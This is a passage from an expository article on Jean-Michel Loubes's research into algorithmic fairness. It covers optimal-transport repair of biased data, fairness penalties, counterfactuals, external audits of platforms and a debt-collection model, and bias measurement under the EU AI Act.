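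Real groups rarely have equal sizes, so the optimal plan may split one person's weight between several destinations. If each person is given the average of their destinations, the two repaired groups do not quite match. Del Barrio and colleagues proposed splitting each record into several weighted copies, which makes the match exact. They trained two models on 27,325 people from *Adult*, using five numerical variables (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and working hours), and repaired the data of 2,500 others.

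| Model and repair | Error | Disparate impact by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no repair | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, averaged destinations | 21.8% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression, one variable at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest, no repair | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random forest, averaged destinations | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Random forest, one variable at a time | 21.5% | 1.09 |
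| Random forest, split records | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The construction guarantees the ratio of 1 for split records, so the errors are more informative. Parity barely increased the logistic regression's error, but it removed nearly all of the random forest's advantage over that simpler model. A random forest combines many decision trees. The models were trained on unrepaired data, however, and retraining them on repaired data might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

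A bank may prefer a partial repair. The method of Feldman and others moves everyone a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the barycenter. Del Barrio and colleagues found a weakness in this method. Suppose one group is spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other between −3 and −2. After everyone has moved 80% of the way, the groups lie between 0 and 1 and between −1 and 0. They still don't overlap, so a classifier can identify everyone's group.

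Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired values with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps the original ones. The total variation distance is then at most $1-\lambda$, and for any fixed classifier the error is a weighted average of its errors on the original and the repaired data. To bring the logistic regression to a disparate impact of 0.8, random repair needed $\lambda=0.3$ and gave an error of 20.7%, while the older method needed 0.55 and gave 21.4%. For the random forest both needed 0.5, with errors of 19.3% for random repair and 20.8% for the older method. However, the older method achieved better parity for the forest at higher values of $\lambda$.

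The plan also pairs only the people in the sample, so it gives no repaired values for a new applicant. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) proposes a smooth version of the map.

### The objection that repair discriminates

Repair changes people's data according to their group. In the loan example, a woman with 4 points rises to 5 and a man with 4 points drops to 3. If the cutoff is 4, he no longer gets the loan, while she still does. A court could reasonably see this as refusing a service because of sex, which the French penal code forbids. The bank must also know each applicant's sex to apply the repair. With random repair, two men with identical files can also receive different answers by chance.

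One reply is that repair does as little damage as possible. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) proves that moving groups to their barycenter preserves the order of scores within each group and, among all ways of giving the groups a common distribution, minimizes both the loss of information and a measure of unfairness between individuals. This helps in choosing between repairs, but it does little to answer the man who lost his loan, since he can object to having a common distribution at all.

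The better reply relies on the template. If past discrimination lowered every woman's recorded score by one point and raised every man's by one point, a woman and a man who both have 4 points were never equally good applicants, and the repair restores their true scores of 5 and 3. This defense fails if the recorded difference between women and men is real, and no one can tell from the scores alone which is the case.

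Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, apply the barycenter map separately at each level of ability, so that it equalizes only the predictions for women and men of the same ability and leaves differences between ability levels in place. They prove that the remaining unfairness falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of people used for the correction. The extra error falls at the same rate, and they show that no method can do better. Their correction needs no retraining, but it still uses the sensitive attribute for every prediction. It also assumes that one can work out a person's true ability from their features and group, which the parties to a discrimination case often dispute.

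### Training, counterfactuals and explanation with Laurent Risser

Another way to meet the objection is to use the sensitive attribute only during training. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, added a transport penalty to the quantity that a neural network minimizes:

$$\min_\theta\;\bigl\{R(\theta)+w\,W_2^2(\mu_{\theta,0},\mu_{\theta,1})\bigr\}$$

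Here $R(\theta)$ is the average prediction loss, $\mu_{\theta,0}$ and $\mu_{\theta,1}$ are the distributions of the network's scores in the two groups, and $w$ sets the weight of fairness. The trained network applies the same rule to everyone and does not need group membership as an input, although it may still infer it. Laurent Risser, a CNRS researcher at IMT, has worked with Loubes on most of the practical tools in this area.

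Disparate impact would make a poor penalty because it changes only when someone crosses the cutoff, so it usually provides no direction for gradient descent. The Wasserstein distance changes with every small change in the scores. Risser and colleagues worked out how to estimate its gradient from small batches of data, which makes the method usable on large sets of images. They tested it on *Adult* and two image collections. A second version of the penalty favors similar error rates instead of parity. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) applies the penalty to language processing.

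Transport can also address individual cases. A rejected woman may ask whether a man in her position would have received the loan. Changing only the recorded sex answers this poorly because it can produce a very untypical person. Changing a man's recorded sex, for example, can produce a woman with a typical man's height and weight. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal methods give realistic answers, but they require a full model of how every variable influences the others, and such a model is rarely available.

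In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021, published in a journal in 2024), De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues instead used the transport plan between the groups to find counterparts, building on a 2020 proposal by Emily Black and others. In the loan example, the counterpart of a woman with 4 points is a man with 6, since both are in the middle of their group. An algorithm is fair to her if it treats the two alike. The paper's main theorem is that for some causal models, including common linear ones, optimal transport produces the same counterparts as Pearl's method.

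Outside those cases the two can differ. If the women in a sample are younger than the men, the plan will make a woman's male counterpart older, even though changing someone's sex would not change their age. The method is a reasonable substitute when no causal model exists, but a court should not treat its results as facts about what would have happened.

Most of this work dates from before 2025, and other researchers have since applied the mathematics to new problems. In *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints*, Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 repair paper among works that use transport to make predictions fair, but they study whether a transport plan is itself fair. If richer families live near a city's elite schools, assigning pupils to the nearest school segregates them by wealth. The paper's algorithm lets the city require, for example, that 60% of poorer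 pupils go to elite schools, and then finds the best plan that meets the target.

Loubes, Risser, Gamboa and Bachoc also built an explanation tool with Max Halford in the Ethik-IA project. According to *Fairness & Robustness in Machine Learning*, the method stresses the input variables of a model whose inner workings are hidden and analyzes how each affects the decisions, so users can see which variables influence them most. The project won a CNRS innovation prize, and the team planned to release the method as a Python toolbox.

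## Auditing and regulating AI systems

Outside auditors often have to examine an algorithm without its owner's cooperation, so they can only send it queries and study the answers. Loubes has worked on this problem at Inria's Regalia project with Benoit Rottembourg, who studies how to audit online platforms from outside.

### Regalia's audits of online platforms

The Regalia team described its early work in Inria's *Réponse à la consultation publique sur l'accès aux données des plateformes*, a 2022 submission to the French media regulator Arcom. The team dated its start to June 2020, although the national register, RNSR, lists 2025. By 2022 it had studied meal delivery services, travel sites and short-term rental sites. It was more interested in how platforms recommend and price things than in their content. For example, it could test whether a video service pushes harmful content at one type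 of customer by inventing customers of two types and comparing what each receives.

The team worked with PEReN, a government office that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms, and shared its data with the finance ministry. It collected the data by scraping, using a program to read sites' pages automatically. It did not tell the platforms, and thought this was probably one reason the studies succeeded. Working with platforms had gone worse. The team gave up a study of a social network's recommendations after being refused access, and two joint projects with large platforms were running several semesters late.

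Scraping can also affect what it measures. If a program looks at hotels without ever booking one, the platform's algorithm may treat the prices as too high.

In an article the same year, Rottembourg listed four requirements for a black-box audit, in which the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. The queries must represent the platform's real activity. They must not look like a test, because the platform could then change its answers. They must cover enough cases to reveal any serious harm, and they must be few in number. The last two requirements conflict, since covering more cases takes more queries.

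Rottembourg suggested treating an audit like the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays between untried slot machines and ones that have already paid well. An auditor can likewise divide a limited number of queries between unexplored cases and cases that already look suspicious. Rottembourg mainly contributes this kind of search to the partnership, while Loubes contributes the statistics, in particular which measure of bias to calculate and how far to trust it.

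### The debt-collection case

In April 2025 Loubes and colleagues presented a case in which the auditors had the records themselves. More than 2% of subscriptions for services such as telephone and water go unpaid each month, and one telephone operator can have several million unpaid accounts a year, worth over €100 million. Collectors use fixed rules and predictive scores to decide whether to email, text or call a customer or send a bailiff. They treat customers differently in order to recover as much money as possible, quickly and cheaply.

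The data came through a private French collection operator and covered 900,000 unpaid telephone accounts, all since closed, that entered collection between January and March 2023. Customers lost their line after 10 days, and their debt went to a collection company after 80. The team compared six models that predict whether a customer will pay by day 20. Loubes and colleagues describe the best model as their own, so the results are not an evaluation of the system the operator used.

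On 300,000 test accounts, that model had a disparate impact of 0.98 for sex, which is almost perfect parity. An auditor could have stopped at that figure, but the team also examined smaller groups. They found zones, holding nearly 3% of the people, where the ratio fell as low as 0.4, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.65. Men were the disadvantaged group.

A zone is a set of customers defined by ranges of the variables, for example an age range combined with a range of contract lengths. An overall ratio can easily hide one. Suppose men receive favorable predictions as often as women among 97% of customers, but only 0.4 times as often among the other 3%. If women's rate is the same everywhere, the overall ratio is

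$$0.97\times 1+0.03\times 0.4\approx 0.98$$

The worst zone is hard to find because the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of variables, so the team used a random search. The team scattered 1,000 "balls" over the data, each containing similar customers, then calculated the disparate impact inside each ball and kept the most biased. It repeated this process seven times. The search takes about ten seconds on a database of a million customers. The team also wanted zones that an auditor could describe in plain words, and planned to release the method as a software library.

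Different models and fairness criteria produced different zones. In the zone that the team examined, a neural network treated men and women more equally than the other models did, with little loss of accuracy. Switching to it might help the men in that zone, but the network could treat men and women less equally in other zones.

### How much of the bias could be chance

Seven rounds of 1,000 balls give the auditor 7,000 chances to find an extreme ratio by luck. An ordinary 95% interval assumes the auditor chose the zone before seeing the results, and Loubes and colleagues described no correction for the search.

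The width of the interval adds to the doubt. If the team used the standard formula, an interval from 0.15 to 0.65 means that men, women or both received at most about twenty favorable predictions in that zone. With numbers that small, a perfectly fair model would produce a ratio of 0.4 or lower in about one zone in 500, or about a dozen of the 7,000. This calculation is rough because the zones overlap and may differ in size, but it shows that a ratio of 0.4 found this way is weak evidence until someone has checked it.

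The team recognized the danger, and its first precaution was to check that chance alone does not explain the result. One standard way is to search for zones in half the accounts and then measure the ratio in the other half. Another is to repeatedly shuffle the recorded sexes at random, rerun the search each time, and count how often an equally bad zone appears. At ten seconds a search, 1,000 repetitions would take less than three hours.

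Loubes and colleagues also proposed switching the men's recorded sex to female to see how the predictions change. They warned that this test can miss bias that comes through related variables. For example, contract length is related to age, and the number of telephone lines is related to family size. Their last check was to compare the model with the manual rules it replaces, which may have been very biased themselves. This comparison helps a company decide whether to adopt the model, but it does little for customers whom both would treat unfairly.

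They said that a ratio below 0.8 is enough for journalism. But without the check for chance, a newspaper that published the 0.4 ratio could be reporting noise.

### What an audit can certify

Two of Loubes's statements about certification seem to conflict. In *Towards Compliance of AI Algorithms*, a 2024 conference keynote abstract, he wrote that audits based on optimal transport can "certify the presence of disloyal behavior". A year later, he and his Regalia colleagues said that subsampling cannot certify an algorithm's bias, because different subsamples of the same test data give different values.

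The statements are compatible if the first is about whether bias exists and the second is about its exact size. If an auditor draws a random sample and finds a confidence interval wholly below 0.8, the auditor can conclude, at a stated risk of error, that the ratio is below 0.8. A second sample would give a somewhat different ratio, so the auditor cannot certify a single figure. Taken literally, the 2025 statement is too strong, because confidence intervals account for differences between random samples, and Loubes helped develop one for disparate impact.

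A sample from the wrong population is a more serious problem. Suppose a bank approves 25% of female applicants over 40 and 50% of all other applicants. If half of each sex in the test data is over 40, the disparate impact is 0.75. If only a fifth of each sex is over 40, it is 0.9. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and collecting more data from the same population will not correct the error. Loubes therefore asked whether an audit measures the bias of the data, of the algorithm, or of the algorithm relative to the data.

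*P2NIA* (2025), which Rottembourg co-wrote, shows that an auditor who does not know the platform's population will get a biased estimate, and proposes that the auditor and platform work together. But a sample chosen by the audited company can look representative and still mislead the auditor. Outside auditors therefore have to choose between data they collect themselves, which may not match the real users, and data from the company, which has an interest in the result.

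In 2023 Loubes and Risser described research on disloyalty as finding an algorithm's "true" loss function, meaning the goal it actually optimizes, and gave the example of a price that depends on the customer's location. Loubes had chosen the same theme that May for a seminar at the Toulouse School of Economics, *Can we regulate bias and disloyalty of algorithmic decisions?* An audit using a transport distance can certify that prices differ between two places, but it cannot show why, since higher delivery costs could produce the same difference. Calling the difference disloyal requires evidence about what the company promised or was trying to do.

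Loubes made two recommendations in 2025. The first was to prepare for the worst case. Instead of a single value from the sample $P_n$, the auditor reports the largest bias found among all distributions close to it:

$$\max_{Q:\;d(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon} B_Q(f)$$

Here $B_Q(f)$ is the bias of the algorithm $f$ measured on the distribution $Q$, and $d$ is a distance such as the Wasserstein distance. If a bank approves 42 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.84, above the usual threshold. Replacing three of the approved women with three refused ones would lower it to 0.78, so a robust measure would show that the bank passed narrowly. The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, and the mathematics does not determine which value to choose. A tiny value adds almost nothing to the ordinary measure, while a large one makes nearly every algorithm fail.

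His second recommendation was to measure bias locally. The auditor automatically divides the population into zones of similar people, then measures and repairs the bias in each zone. Loubes also proposed dividing the model into the concepts it learns. Local measures would have detected the debt-collection zones, if those zones are real. But smaller zones contain fewer people, so the intervals around their bias estimates are wider.

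### Documentation and evidence in court

Philippe Besse, Loubes's co-author on the 2018 article about everyday AI, was more doubtful about audits. In *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA*, Besse (2021) worked through a credit-score example and concluded that auditing a learning algorithm after the fact is difficult and perhaps impossible. He wanted each system to be documented precisely and exhaustively beforehand, and the people who will be responsible for such systems to be trained in these questions.

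The objection is strong for training data, because an examiner who sees only a model's answers may never learn which groups its training examples left out. The debt-collection team largely avoided this problem because it had the records and its own models. An audit that scrapes a delivery platform doesn't have that advantage. But the company writes the documentation, so someone still has to check that it is true. Besse presented documentation as preparation for an audit, so his argument is mainly against audits that rely only on a model's answers.

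Even a statistically sound audit may carry little weight in court. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, distinguished checks of a precise rule from open-ended investigations. If a travel site declares that it ranks flights by price, one flight listed above a cheaper one proves a violation, and anyone can repeat the search. If an auditor finds no violation in $N$ queries, the auditor can conclude only that violations are probably rarer than about one in $N$. In an open-ended investigation, the auditor usually builds and studies an approximate copy of the algorithm, and the other side can always question the copy's accuracy.

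Regalia's search for biased zones is also open-ended, and a court could reasonably distrust it. But once the search finds a zone, the auditor can define it by a precise rule and test that rule on new accounts. This test would address the possibility that the bias appeared by chance, and it would be easier to defend in court than the search.

French judges can refuse unfairly obtained evidence, such as data collected by breaking a site's terms of use, unless the breach was necessary and proportionate. Regalia's platform studies relied on secret scraping, so their results could be inadmissible. A regulator with legal powers of inspection, or an auditor with a contract, avoids most of this risk. Le Merrer and colleagues noted in 2022 that courts had not yet decided how much weight an open-ended audit deserves. They thought official European standards could one day strengthen the results of certified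 audit algorithms.

### Standards and the AI Act

Loubes has worked on standards since 2024 as a member of AI groups at AFNOR, the French standards body, and CEN-CENELEC, its European counterparts. He lists this work on his homepage without naming the texts involved. In a 2021 talk, *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, Loubes and Risser had already called for agreed definitions and norms for measuring bias, closer work between designers and regulators, and "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers can try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

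The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take appropriate measures. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related duties under the Act. Article 9 requires providers to continuously manage risks to fundamental rights, including risks from biased outputs. Article 14 requires human oversight so that people can correct such outputs. Article 15 covers accuracy and feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from and so increase its bias.

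Under a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. But *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the amendment specifies how to measure bias. The choice falls to providers, standards bodies and those who interpret EU discrimination law.

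Loubes and his co-authors had found much the same gap in French law in 2018. The gap matters because a model can pass one measure and fail another, as the bank's perfect predictor of repayment does. If providers may choose the measure, they can pick one their model passes. In a 2022 article on the draft Act, Besse described compliance as a search for the least bad compromise between requirements such as accuracy, robustness, explainability and the control of bias.

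In the 2021 talk, Loubes and Risser also criticized European rules for emphasizing good data without sensitive variables. They pointed to the *Adult* income data, where removing sex had hardly helped. France's financial supervisor, ACPR, has since taken a similar view, writing in July that AI had made it largely obsolete to pursue fairness by ignoring sensitive variables (ACPR, 2026). Its view may soon matter more, since in *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026) it expected to help enforce the Act in finance, subject to a vote in Parliament.

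Loubes leads an ANR project on AI regulation, which is probably RegulIA. A 2025 job notice from Université de Toulouse describes RegulIA as an ANR project on auditing machine learning algorithms, but does not mention Loubes. The university was looking for a master's student to analyze what the AI Act requires of generative models, test such models for robustness and correct their biases. Loubes and Risser had named auditing generative models as a future task in 2023.

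Loubes has consistently supported regulation in public and presented it as a technical problem that researchers should help to solve. In his 2024 keynote abstract, he predicted that European law would make AI audits as necessary as quality standards for goods and services. He added that audits are also commercially useful because the same methods can detect changes in industrial data that make a system perform worse.

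In a statement published by ANITI, the TRIAL chair's team cites the 2023 open letter that asked developers to focus on making existing AI systems safer and more trustworthy. The letter also called for new regulators, audits and certification, and the team describes the AI Act as a first step towards them. The statement omits the letter's better-known demand for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In his own talks, Loubes discusses bias, robustness and explanation but takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI.
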